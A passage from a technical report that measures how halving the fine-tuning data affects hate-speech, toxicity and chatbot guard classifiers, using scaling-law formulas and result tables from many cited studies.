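Halving the data reduces performance only slightly at 1,000 examples, because fine-tuning has hardly improved the model yet, and at a million, because little reducible error is left. The loss in percentage points is largest in between, when the team has about three times as many labeled examples as pretraining substitutes for.

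In the experiments, however, m grew with n. Hernandez and colleagues found that when fine-tuning data was scarce, the effective data transferred grew as n^0.18, so halving the fine-tuning set reduced it by 12%. Almost all of the effective data in this range comes from pretraining, so if b is 0.5, a 12% reduction raises the reducible error by about 6%. The increase would be almost zero if m were fixed, and 41% for a model with no pretraining.

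The value of pretraining also grew with model size, as N^0.38, where N is the number of parameters. In that setting, a model about 1.4 times as large would make up for losing half the fine-tuning data. A team that wants a disjoint split might therefore be able to recover some of the accuracy with a larger base model, though its checks would be slower and more expensive.

The content of the pretraining data also matters. Replacing half the English text with code in other programming languages made pretraining worth about ten times as much when there was almost no Python to learn from. In particle physics, Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition*, trained models to classify sprays of particles from collider experiments and studied how best to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. Pretraining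 on a narrow range of particle events barely changed the best division, while pretraining on varied events that resembled the final task shifted it strongly toward more data. If a base model's pretraining data contained little of some kind of harmful text, pretraining probably provides few effective examples of it, however large the dataset.

### Where the picture fails

Hernandez and colleagues studied only one target, Python, and only predicting text. They say it is unclear how far the results carry over to training on labeled examples. With very large fine-tuning sets, their smallest models did worse with pretraining than without it, as if m had become negative. They call this ossification, and suggest that pretraining can leave a model less able to adapt. They didn't test whether better training settings would prevent it.

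Other researchers have fitted different formulas, which disagree about whether pretraining makes halving any cheaper. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, took a model with 2.8 billion parameters at 15 stages of its pretraining and fine-tuned each version on five datasets, which ranged from company emails to the genome of a house cat. The chosen formula was

E(n) = c + (A·p^(−α) + G)·n^(−b)

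where p is the number of pretraining steps and G, the transfer gap, is the part of the bracket that no amount of pretraining removes. Pretraining here lowers the whole curve without changing its exponent, so halving multiplies the reducible loss by 2^b however good the base model is. The increase is still smaller in absolute terms for a better base model, because there is less reducible loss to multiply.

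Barnett found exponents from 0.06 to 0.23, which correspond to halving factors of 1.04 to 1.17. But the fine-tuning sets were very small, and the formula with n + m also produces a nearly flat curve at such sizes, so these low exponents can't be used to distinguish it from a plain power law in n.

*Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied image classifiers, which are closer to safety classifiers because they assign labels. Its formula adds separate error terms for pretraining data, model size and fine-tuning data, so better pretraining doesn't change how many points a team loses by halving its fine-tuning data. The paper also found that the amount of fine-tuning data had a comparatively modest effect, which suggests that splitting the data would do less harm.

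A result from medicine suggests the opposite. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) applies Hernandez and colleagues' measure to models that diagnose heart conditions from electrical recordings. Pretraining reduced the data needed on all six tasks. But on three of them, the effective data transferred grew as n raised to a power between 1.78 and 2.59, compared with 0.18 in the Python experiments. At those exponents, halving the fine-tuning set would cut the contribution of pretraining by 71% to 83%. If that contribution makes up most of the effective data, halving the set hurts performance more than it would for a model with no pretraining.

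Another reason for caution is that the transfer experiments are old, and today's base models are trained on far more text. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) reports that further training brings diminishing returns in heavily pretrained models, and suggests that earlier fine-tuning studies may have missed this effect because they used fewer training tokens. A value of m measured on one base model is therefore a poor guide to its value on another.

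### The slow start of fine-tuning

Lin and colleagues call their corrected formula, E(n) = c + B/(D + n^b), the rectified scaling law. The curve it describes starts flat, in the pre-power phase, and later comes close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, in the power phase. According to Lin and colleagues, Hernandez and colleagues would not have seen the pre-power phase because even their smallest datasets were too large.

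The rectified law adds the head start to n^b, whereas the fixed-m formula adds it to n, so the rectified law changes more gradually between phases. With b = 0.5 and D = 100, which corresponds to m = 10,000, the rectified law gives a halving factor of 1.08 at 1,000 examples, 1.17 at 10,000 and 1.29 at 100,000. The fixed-m formula gives 1.02, 1.15 and 1.35.

Lin and colleagues published each model's loss at every doubling of the data, so readers can see the effect of halving directly. The table gives the rise in total loss, including the floor, for two of their 30 models, GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Meta's OPT-6.7b (6.7 billion).

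| Model | Task | From 400 examples to 200 | From 25,600 to 12,800 | From 1.6 million to 0.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | English–Chinese translation | 1.4% | 15.8% | 9.8% |
| GPT-2 | Writing headlines | 3.7% | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| GPT-2 | Following mixed instructions | 2.3% | 8.4% | 10.4% |
| OPT-6.7b | English–Chinese translation | 0.2% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| OPT-6.7b | Writing headlines | 2.3% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
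| OPT-6.7b | Following mixed instructions | 2.1% | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Halving GPT-2's fine-tuning data raises its loss only slightly in the early phase, but later the increase becomes several times larger on two of the three tasks. On translation, the increase is largest in the middle of the range of dataset sizes. On mixed instructions, the hardest task, it peaks at 11.7%, at about 400,000 examples. The pattern is much weaker for the larger model, whose loss never rises by more than 3.2% on any task. Lin and colleagues found that, in general, stronger models entered the power phase with less data and harder tasks delayed it.

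These losses were measured on generated text, whereas a classifier only has to choose between harmful and harmless, which is a much simpler output. Guard models built on recent base models may therefore have a short early phase, or none, for common kinds of harm. The early phase could last much longer for a kind of harm that was rare in the base model's training data, so a classifier could be past it for some categories and still in it for others.

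The early phase of the curve can badly mislead a team that estimates the effect of a split from small pilot runs. On the translation task, doubling GPT-2's data from 1,600 to 3,200 examples lowered its loss by 4%, but doubling it from 12,800 to 25,600 lowered it by 14%. The four training runs that Hoiem and colleagues suggest, from an eighth of the data up to all of it, would reveal this problem. If each doubling lowers the loss by a larger percentage than the one before, the curve is still steepening, and halving the full dataset will raise the loss more than the team would expect from the smaller runs.

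## Measured curves for hate-speech and toxicity classifiers

Several research groups have trained hate-speech and toxicity classifiers on increasingly large samples of labeled posts, so a team no longer has to estimate the effect of training-set size from results in translation or image recognition. The main experiments, from 2019 to 2024, used models that are small by current standards. Most are encoders, which are pretrained models that turn a text into a list of numbers. They have roughly 100 million parameters, and a small added layer uses the numbers to predict the label.

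### Up to 2,000 posts

In *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned encoders on posts in Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi, Arabic and Italian. They drew random samples of 12 sizes, from 10 to 2,000 posts, and repeated each size ten times. For each language, they compared a model pretrained on that language, a multilingual model, and three versions of the multilingual model that they had first fine-tuned on 20,000 English posts. They scored the models by macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful posts.

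The table shows how many points of macro F1 are lost when the data is halved, averaged over the five languages. The averages are calculated here from the published scores.

| Posts before and after halving | Models with no English hate-speech data | Models that first saw 20,000 English posts |
|---|---|---|
| 200 → 100 | 8.9 | 2.5 |
| 400 → 200 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 → 500 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 2,000 → 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

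The English posts work much like the m extra examples in the pretraining formula. They reduce the loss from halving when posts in the target language are scarce, but make almost no difference by 1,000 target-language posts. At 2,000 posts, none of the 25 combinations of model and language lost more than 2 points from halving, and eight lost nothing.

Röttger and colleagues also fitted a straight line to macro F1 against the logarithm of the number of posts. The line implies that every doubling of the data adds the same amount, 5.5 points for the Spanish-only model. But that model scored 0.80 at 500 posts, 0.83 at 1,000 and 0.84 at 2,000, so the last doubling added only 1 point. The steep gains below 200 posts largely determine the line's slope, and a team that relied on it would expect about five times the actual loss in F1 from halving 2,000 posts.

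### Tens of thousands of posts

There is less evidence for larger training sets. In *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz collected 100,000 tweets in English and 100,000 in Turkish, each labeled by five annotators as hateful, offensive or normal. They fine-tuned the encoder BERT, and a Turkish version of it, on 20% to 100% of an 80,000-tweet training set. With 16,000 tweets, the English model kept 98% of its full-data score and the Turkish model 97%.

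In a separate test with 90,000 training tweets, the same two models scored 0.816 in English and 0.777 in Turkish. A 2% loss from the English score is about 1.6 points, and a 3% loss from the Turkish score is about 2.3. Going from 80,000 tweets to 16,000 is about 2.3 halvings, so each halving lowered the score by roughly 0.7 points in English and 1.0 in Turkish.

These are points of weighted F1, which weights each class by its size. Only 7% of the English tweets are hateful, so a 10-point fall in F1 on hateful tweets would lower the weighted score by only 0.7 points. Toraman and colleagues found that the English model's score on hateful tweets improved most as the data grew, while its score on normal tweets levelled off early. Halving the data therefore probably lowers F1 on hateful tweets by more than 0.7 points.

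Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022), in *Is More Data Better?*, found that 2,000 well-chosen posts could match 20,000. They used active learning, repeatedly selecting the 50 posts with the classifier's least certain predictions for annotators to label next. Across six datasets built from Wikipedia comments and tweets, a small encoder averaged a macro F1 of 0.88 with all 20,000 posts and 0.89 at its best point within the first 2,000 selected ones. The 0.89 is somewhat inflated because the researchers took the highest test score reached along the way.

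A random half of the data also differs from a selected tenth, because when only 5% or 10% of the posts were abusive, the classifier selected abusive ones until the two classes were nearly balanced. This probably explains part of the result, since the number of harmful examples seems to matter more than the total. *DefVerify* (2024) reports that shrinking a hate-speech dataset of about 33,000 posts lowered scores only slightly, while training on a version with just 10% hateful posts led to much lower scores on other datasets. In *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025), the encoder RoBERTa was more accurate after training on a balanced set of 267,000 posts than on an unbalanced set of 451,000, although the two sets also differ in other ways.

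A disjoint split keeps the share of harmful examples the same but halves their number. If a team has 20,000 posts, of which 1,000 are harmful, the losses measured near 1,000 posts may be a better guide than those measured near 20,000.

### With and without pretraining

The oldest of these curves come from classifiers that had no pretraining. In *Detecting Toxic Content Online and the Effect of Training Data*, Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2019) trained three classifiers on 16,225 toxic comments from Wikipedia discussion pages to identify which of six kinds of toxicity each comment contained. The classifiers were a convolutional network (CNN), which detects patterns in short runs of words; an LSTM, a network that processes words in order and retains information from earlier ones; and a support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary between classes using the frequencies of words and word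 pairs.

Trained on the full dataset, the CNN had an overall F1 of 85.8, the LSTM 83.8 and the SVM 79.2. All three improved fastest over the first quarter of the data, about 4,000 comments, and had nearly levelled off by 80%. The CNN's scores on the three rarest labels, which had between 478 and 1,595 comments each, were still rising when all the data was used. Halving this dataset would therefore have hurt the detection of threats and identity-based hate more than that of insults.

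In *Does Fine-tuning a Classifier Help in Low-budget Scenarios?*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez, Primadhanty and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of pretraining from that of the model. They tested BERT with and without pretraining, and compared it with a max-entropy classifier, a simple model that adds up weighted features of the text. The max-entropy classifier used either pretrained BERT's internal features or counts of words and phrases. The table gives F1 on toxic comments, first averaged over training sets of 100 to 1,000 comments, then for the full datasets of 224,000 Wikipedia comments and 2 million comments from the Civil Comments platform.

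| Model | Wikipedia, 100–1,000 | Wikipedia, all | Civil Comments, 100–1,000 | Civil Comments, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-entropy, word counts | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Max-entropy, BERT features | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| BERT, no pretraining | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| BERT, pretrained | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.70 |

With few examples, pretraining matters far more than the choice of model. With all the data, the max-entropy classifier does slightly better on plain word counts than on BERT's features. Fine-tuned BERT scores highest on the full datasets, but when the data shrinks it loses 17 points on Wikipedia and 44 on Civil Comments, while the classifier on fixed BERT features loses 11 and 25. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the exponent is often larger when fine-tuning updates the whole model. A team could lose less from splitting its data by leaving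 the pretrained model fixed, but on these datasets its scores would be 7 to 13 points lower.

Pretraining can also help more than a fivefold increase in data. In Toraman and colleagues' English experiments, BERT scored about 0.80 with 16,000 tweets, while an LSTM scored 0.79 with 90,000.

The clearest recent comparison comes from a different task, sorting customer-support messages. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a 395-million-parameter encoder and a word-count classifier on the same examples. Halving the data from 2,818 examples to 1,413 lowered the encoder's accuracy by 2.1 points and the word-count classifier's by 4.1. At about 560 examples, halving lowered the encoder's accuracy by 5.2 points and the word-count classifier's by 9.5.

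### Curves from 2025 and 2026

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained four encoders to detect hostility toward immigrants in German TikTok comments, with ten runs per setting. Crowdworkers labeled one version of the training data, and the language models GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 each labeled another. The encoders were all tested on the same human-labeled data. The table gives macro F1 in points, averaged here over the four encoders.

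| Source of training labels | 530 comments | 3,800 comments | 24,774 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 69.1 | 73.2 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.4 | 73.9 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 66.8 | 71.0 | 73.5 |

Each halving of the training data lowered macro F1 by 0.4 to 0.9 points between 24,774 and 3,800 comments, and by 1.2 to 1.5 points between 3,800 and 530. F1 on hostile comments alone fell faster. With crowdworkers' labels, it dropped 2.4 points per halving between 3,800 and 530 comments, compared with 1.4 for macro F1. One encoder scored higher with 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels than with 24,774.

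The curves look much like the older ones, but labels have become far cheaper. The crowdworkers' 3,800 labels cost $316, while GPT-5.2 labeled the whole pool for $28. A team that splits its data may now be able to replace the missing half cheaply, but both layers then learn the same labeler's biases. Both language models, for example, labeled comments about border control as hostile far more often than people did.

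Other recent results are mixed. In *MUTEX* (2026), a study on detecting toxic phrases in Urdu, the last fifth of a 14,342-example training set added only 0.7 points of F1. *Beyond Hate* (2026) reports that one vision-language model barely improved as the number of labeled hateful memes grew toward 2,000, while another improved early and then stalled. But in *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (2026), classifiers judging the sentiment of social media posts in African languages were still improving as they reached the full training set. In 11 of 12 languages, they needed all of it to come within 5% of their full-data score.

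The choice of measure can matter more than the age of the model. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) describes a detector built on the outputs of a large language model. When its training set grew from 500 to 2,000 examples, recall rose by 1.4 points at a false-positive rate of 10% but by 6.9 points at 1%.

### The cost of halving

The next table puts the results together. Its last two columns are calculated here from the published scores. Where a study did not test n and n/2 directly, they give an average over all the halvings between the two sizes. The local exponent treats 1 − F1 as the error and ignores the floor:

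b = log₂[(1 − F1(n/2)) / (1 − F1(n))]

| Range | Source | Classifier | Sizes compared | F1 points lost per halving | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 | Röttger and colleagues | Encoders, five languages | 1,000 → 500 | 1.8 | 0.09 |
| About 1,000 | Same | Same | 2,000 → 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| About 1,000 | Hakimi and colleagues | Encoders, crowdworkers' labels | 3,800 → 530 | 1.4 | 0.07 |
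| About 10,000 | Same | Encoders, GPT-5.2 labels | 24,774 → 3,800 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| About 10,000 | Same | Encoders, Qwen3.5 labels | 24,774 → 3,800 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| About 10,000 | Kirk and colleagues | Small encoder | 20,000 → 2,000, selected | None | – |
| Up to 100,000 | Toraman and colleagues | BERT, English | 80,000 → 16,000 | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| Up to 100,000 | Same | BERT, Turkish | 80,000 → 16,000 | 1.0 | 0.06 |
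| Hundreds to all | Gonzalez-Gutierrez and colleagues | Pretrained BERT, Wikipedia | 224,000 → about 500 | About 2 | 0.07 |
| Hundreds to all | Same | Word counts, Wikipedia | 224,000 → about 500 | About 4 | 0.11 |
| Hundreds to all | Same | Pretrained BERT, Civil Comments | 2 million → about 500 | About 4 | 0.11 |
| Hundreds to all | Same | Word counts, Civil Comments | 2 million → about 500 | About 4 | 0.10 |

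The rows from Gonzalez-Gutierrez and colleagues are the roughest, because they divide one large difference evenly across 9 to 12 halvings. They also measure F1 on toxic comments only, which tends to fall faster than the averages in the other rows. For pretrained encoders, halving a random sample lowers macro F1 by 1 to 2 points near 1,000 examples and usually by less than 1 point at 10,000 or more.

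The local exponents are far below the 0.24 to 0.73 that Hoiem and colleagues found for fine-tuned image classifiers, mainly because they are calculated without subtracting the floor. In Röttger and colleagues' scores, 1 − F1 averaged over all 25 combinations is 30.8 points at 500 posts, 29.0 at 1,000 and 28.0 at 2,000. The two drops, before rounding, are 1.80 and 0.96 points. In a power law with a floor and exponent b, their ratio equals 2^b, which gives a b of about 0.9 and a floor of about 27 points. This exponent is very uncertain because the published scores are rounded. But even if b were 0.5, more data could remove only 2 or 3 of the 28 points left at 2,000 posts.

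That floor is probably too high for larger datasets. The same fit predicts that halving 16,000 posts would lose less than 0.2 points, whereas studies near that size found losses of 0.4 to 1.0. The comparison is loose because the datasets differ, but Hutter's model of rare kinds also predicts a slow tail.

A loss of 1 point is also hard to detect. Masud, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection*, trained a small added layer on fixed BERT models and changed only the random seeds used in pretraining and training. The best of the 15 seed combinations beat the worst by more than 3 points of macro F1 on five of seven datasets, and by 8.4 points on one. If a team trains each layer once, the random seeds may affect the scores more than the split does.

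### Posts unlike the training data

All the losses in the table were measured on test posts that resemble the training posts. Röttger and colleagues also tested their models on Multilingual HateCheck, a suite of about 3,000 test cases per language that covers many kinds of hate along with harmless posts that are easy to mistake for it. Halving the Spanish data from 2,000 posts to 1,000 lowered the Spanish-only model's score by 4 points on HateCheck, compared with 1 point on the ordinary test.

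In Hindi and Arabic, more training data lowered scores on HateCheck. One model, first trained on deliberately difficult English posts, scored 0.67 on the Arabic HateCheck after training on 10 Arabic posts, 0.37 after 1,000 and 0.31 after 2,000. Yet with 2,000 posts it scored 0.70 on the ordinary Arabic test. Röttger and colleagues attribute the drop to narrow training data, because the Arabic posts came from keyword searches for hatred between Islamic sects. As the models saw more of these posts, they came closer to labeling everything on HateCheck harmless. Halving such a dataset improves the HateCheck score, but classifiers trained on either half would still be poor at detecting other kinds of hate.

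### Label disagreement and the error floor

Much of the apparent floor comes from people disagreeing about what counts as hateful. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. It was about 0.4 for Toraman and colleagues' tweets and 0.43 to 0.49 for Hakimi and colleagues' comments. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites 0.5 for Wikipedia comments and 0.38 among researchers who already knew the definition of hate speech.

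Suppose 60% of all possible annotators would call a post hateful, and the dataset labels it by the majority vote of three. The label will be hateful with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. A classifier does best by calling every such post hateful, but it will still disagree with the recorded label 35% of the time. If a fifth of the test posts are like this, they add 7 percentage points to the error floor. More training data can't remove those points, because the test labels depend on which annotators happened to vote.

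Classifiers may already be close to this limit. Toraman and colleagues had five annotators label each tweet. All five agreed on 38% of the tweets, four on 26% and three on 28%, and a curator decided the remaining 8%. A randomly chosen annotator would therefore match the final label about 79% of the time. BERT matched it 82% of the time in English, and its Turkish counterpart 78%.

Changing the training method does not seem to improve accuracy on posts near the line between hateful and merely offensive. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compares three ways of training on HateXplain, a dataset that records each annotator's label, and none of them improved accuracy on these posts. When two annotators labeled such a post differently, they still highlighted much the same words 73% of the time, which suggests that they drew the line in different places and were not simply careless.

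Disagreement can also hide part of the cost of halving. If a share η of the test labels is wrong, and these mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, a true error rate e appears as

measured error = η + (1 − 2η)·e

The noise raises the floor by η and multiplies every measured difference between two classifiers by 1 − 2η. An expert who rechecked 120 of Hakimi and colleagues' test comments disagreed with the majority label on 12% of them. If the expert was right each time, a split that raised the true error by 2 points would raise the measured error by only 1.5. The correction is approximate because wrong labels cluster on posts that classifiers also tend to get wrong.

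Where labels are more consistent, the error floor is lower and more of the remaining error depends on the amount of data. In Khan and Misri's support-message task, an independent model disagreed with only 3.5% of the test labels. The encoder's local exponent, calculated from accuracy, was 0.21 at 2,818 examples, several times larger than the exponents in the hate-speech studies at similar sizes.

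Better labels can also make up for the loss from splitting the data. Hakimi and colleagues got more useful labels from GPT-5.2 by replacing one broad question with two narrower ones: whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays immigrants negatively. With 3,800 comments, the narrower questions raised macro F1 by 1.8 to 5.0 points, while halving the data at that size lowered it by about 1.2 points.

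## Measured curves for language-model safety classifiers

The hate-speech and toxicity classifiers described so far are mostly small encoders. A guard model for a chatbot usually starts from a much larger language model, pretrained on far more text, so it might need fewer labeled examples. Few researchers have measured how a guard model's accuracy changes with the size of its training set, and in several of their experiments something besides the size also changed.

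### From 87,000 examples to 500

The most detailed measurements come from *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025), an NVIDIA study of reasoning guards, which write an explanation before they give a verdict. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on WildGuardMix, a dataset of prompts and chatbot replies. Many of the prompts are jailbreaks, written to get around a model's safeguards. WildGuardMix supplies only labels, so the researchers had a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, write an explanation for each one.

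They drew four random subsets at each of four sizes, trained a classifier on each subset, and averaged F1 over nine public tests, five for classifying prompts and four for classifying replies. They also trained one classifier on the full training set of 86,759 examples. The table gives F1 in points.

| Training examples | Mean F1 | Standard deviation between subsets | Prompt tests | Reply tests |
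|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 74.6 | 1.6 | 72.6 | 77.3 |
| 1,000 | 78.0 | 0.3 | 77.9 | 78.0 |
| 2,500 | 82.8 | 0.4 | 84.0 | 81.2 |
| 5,000 | 84.0 | 0.5 | 84.4 | 82.7 |
| 86,759 | 84.1 | – | 84.6 | 83.6 |

The four halvings from the full set to 5,000 examples lower performance by 0.1 points in total. Halving again to 2,500 lowers it by 1.2 points. Cutting the data from 2,500 to 1,000, about 1.3 halvings, lowers it by 3.6 points per halving, and halving from 1,000 to 500 lowers it by 3.4 points.

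The losses below 5,000 examples are larger than chance would explain. At both 2,500 and 5,000 examples, scores varied by about half a point between subsets of the same size, so the difference between the two averages is uncertain by roughly 0.3 points, a quarter of the measured loss. A team that trained only one guard on each amount of data would typically measure a loss between 0.6 and 1.8 points. The gap between 5,000 examples and the full set is too small to distinguish from zero.

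The published average for 5,000 examples, 84.0, is also slightly higher than its component scores imply. Five prompt tests averaging 84.4 and four reply tests averaging 82.7 give an overall average of 83.6. The averages in the other rows match their component scores. If 83.6 is correct, halving the 5,000 examples lowers the average by 0.8 points, and using the full set instead of 5,000 examples raises it by 0.5 points.

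Scores on prompts and replies also level off at different training-set sizes. Going from 5,000 examples to 2,500 lowered the guards' scores by 0.4 points on prompts and 1.5 on replies. Even with 5,000 examples, they scored 0.9 points below the full-set guard on replies. A team that uses separate layers to check prompts and replies needs a learning curve for each.

### Fewer examples or less training?

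Halving a training set of 1,000 examples lowered these guards' performance almost twice as much as it lowered that of Röttger and colleagues' encoders. This is odd because larger pretrained models usually need less data. The drop was probably larger because the guards given fewer examples also received less training.

Sreedhar and colleagues trained every guard in the size test for the same number of epochs, or passes through the training set. Their appendix gives the settings as five epochs in batches of 32. Training updates the model once per batch, so guards trained on less data also received fewer updates. The table lists the number of updates, calculated from those settings.

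| Examples | Epochs | Updates | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 78 | 74.6 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 156 | 78.0 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 391 | 82.8 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 781 | 84.0 |
| 86,759 | 5 | about 13,600 | 84.1 |
| 500 | 50 | 781 | 82.8 |

Without any fine-tuning, the Llama model scores 77.4 on the same tests. Its score was lower than that after 78 updates and barely higher after 156. Training probably stopped before the model had adjusted to the new format of explanation and verdict. A lack of examples is a less likely cause, since the model could already do the task fairly well with none.

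The last row of the table comes from a separate experiment that tests this. The researchers trained a guard on 500 examples for 50 epochs, which gives it as many updates as 5,000 examples for five epochs. They report that it came within 3% of the full-set guard. Their main results include a 500-example guard with an F1 of 82.8 but don't list its number of epochs. The appendix average for 500 examples and five epochs is 8.2 points lower, a gap five times the standard deviation between subsets, so the guard at 82.8 is almost certainly the one trained for 50 epochs.

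Cutting the data from 5,000 examples to 500 lowers F1 by 9.4 points when the number of epochs is held equal, but by only 1.2 points, or about 0.4 per halving, when the number of updates is held equal. Most of the steep part of the curve was therefore an effect of short training. The 0.4 figure is rough because it comes from a single guard, and F1 differed by 1.6 points between subsets of 500 examples in the main experiment.

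A team that splits its data in half between two layers can avoid undertraining them by doubling the number of epochs. Each layer then takes as much computation to train as one classifier would on the full set. If the team leaves the number of epochs unchanged, it may attribute worse performance to the split when longer training would have prevented it.

The full-set guard had 17 times as many examples and updates as the guards trained on 5,000 examples, but its average hardly moved, so short training doesn't explain the plateau above 5,000. A likelier explanation is that most of the extra examples were easy. When the researchers ran a trained guard four times on each WildGuardMix training example, it gave the right answer every time on 85% of them. The guard had probably seen some of these examples in training, so the true share of easy ones may be lower. The researchers then added extra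 copies of the examples that the guard had got right only two or three times and trained it further, which raised the average to 84.8. The guard could still learn from WildGuardMix, but mostly from a small part of the data.

The plateau could also come later for guards that learn from labels alone. DeepSeek-R1's explanations averaged about 300 tokens, so a training example contained much more than the word "harmful" or "harmless". Sreedhar and colleagues conclude that reasoning guards need less data than other guards, because the reasoning guards trained on 5,000 examples did slightly better than a label-only guard trained on the full set, which scored 83.2. But they didn't train the label-only guard on smaller sets, so its curve might be just as flat. The size test also used only one base model.

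### Losses that the average hides

The next table breaks the results down by test, because an average over nine tests can stay flat while individual scores change a great deal. It includes two guards trained on Aegis 2.0 instead of WildGuardMix, one on all of the training data and one on 5,000 examples. The guard trained on 500 examples is the one that apparently had 50 epochs.

| Test | WildGuardMix, all | WildGuardMix, 5,000 | WildGuardMix, 500 | Aegis, all | Aegis, 5,000 |
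|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard prompts | 88.2 | 86.9 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 87.0 |
| Aegis prompts | 83.8 | 84.9 | 82.2 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation prompts | 79.3 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 78.1 | 79.6 |
| SimpleSafetyTests prompts | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| ToxicChat prompts | 72.5 | 75.0 | 73.2 | 74.2 | 74.9 |
| WildGuard replies | 78.5 | 77.7 | 71.6 | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| Aegis replies | 77.0 | 75.6 | 74.7 | 84.4 | 74.0 |
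| XSTest replies | 93.8 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 93.0 | 91.9 |
| JailbreakBench replies | 85.0 | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.8 | 88.7 |
| Average of all nine | 84.1 | 84.2 | 82.8 | 84.6 | 84.1 |

Training on 5,000 WildGuardMix examples instead of the full set lowered F1 by about a point on each of the two WildGuard tests, which resemble the training data. It raised F1 by 2.5 points on ToxicChat and 1.7 on JailbreakBench, which come from other sources, and these gains offset the losses in the average. The guard trained on 500 examples had a respectable average but scored 6.1 points lower on WildGuard replies than the 5,000-example guard.

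The largest loss is in the last two columns. Training on 5,000 Aegis examples instead of the full set lowered the average by only 0.5 points, but F1 on Aegis replies dropped from 84.4 to 74.0. The guard trained on 5,000 Aegis examples scored lower on this test than all three WildGuardMix guards in the table, although its training data came from the same source as the test.

A 10-point drop is too large to dismiss as random variation between runs of the same guard, which changed reply scores by less than a point. Some of the drop may have a cause other than the smaller training set, because scores on Aegis replies also depend heavily on how the guard is trained to explain its labels. With the full WildGuardMix training set, the label-only guard scored 81.2 on this test and the reasoning guard scored 77.0. Also, only one Aegis guard was trained on 5,000 examples, and another random subset might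 have produced a better score.

Still, the loss is plausible here because Aegis 2.0 has its own labeling conventions, such as marking harmless fragments of conversation as unsafe. A model cannot learn these conventions from pretraining and may need many examples to pick them up. Much of the other tests requires only common sense about harm, which takes far fewer examples to learn.

A safety team's rules, much like those of the Aegis test, are particular to it. For example, a guard may have to apply one company's definition of a dangerous biology question. The average over public benchmarks may then badly understate how much halving the data hurts the guard, so the team should measure the effect on held-out examples labeled under its own rules.

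Writing the rules into the guard's instructions may reduce the need for examples. Sreedhar and colleagues also tested their guards on policies absent from the training data, such as a ban on tax advice, with each policy stated in the instructions. Average F1 was 87.8 with the full training set, 87.1 with 5,000 examples and 86.4 with 500. Repeated runs of the same guard varied by up to 1.3 points, so these differences could be noise.

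### A pool of about 2,000 examples

Halving the training data reduced performance more in a recent experiment that had much less data to begin with. In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier of the same name to predict whether a chatbot's reply would be harmful, using the chatbot's internal activations when it had produced only the first token. To label the training data, they let the chatbot finish each reply, had three language models judge it, and kept only the replies on which all three agreed.

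One study compares ForeSight with four rival methods, each trained on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of a pool drawn from five safety benchmarks. The published label counts imply that the full pool held about 2,100 or 2,400 training examples, depending on which of two chatbots wrote the replies. ForeSight, Latent Guard and TPC use the chatbot's internal activations, MULI uses its probabilities for the first token of the reply, and the encoder RoBERTa receives the first ten tokens as text.

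| Method | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | F1 points lost by halving the full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForeSight | 63.4 | 68.6 | 70.0 | 72.1 | 3.6 |
| Latent Guard | 62.8 | 65.4 | 66.6 | 68.8 | 3.4 |
| RoBERTa | 49.8 | 49.8 | 49.8 | 49.8 | 0 |
| TPC | 31.3 | 31.3 | 44.0 | 46.1 | 14.8 |
| MULI | 43.7 | 43.0 | 44.3 | 45.9 | 2.9 |

The two best methods lost about 3.5 points when the pool was halved, roughly three times what NVIDIA's guards lost going from 5,000 to 2,500 examples. The task is harder, and these detectors use a small classifier trained on fixed activations instead of adjusting the language model itself. The cleaner labels may also contribute by lowering the error floor.

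The number of harmful examples may have been very small. If the replies came from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, about 37% of the pool was harmful, or roughly 770 training examples. If they came from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which refused far more often, under 8% was harmful, and half the pool would contain about 90 harmful replies.

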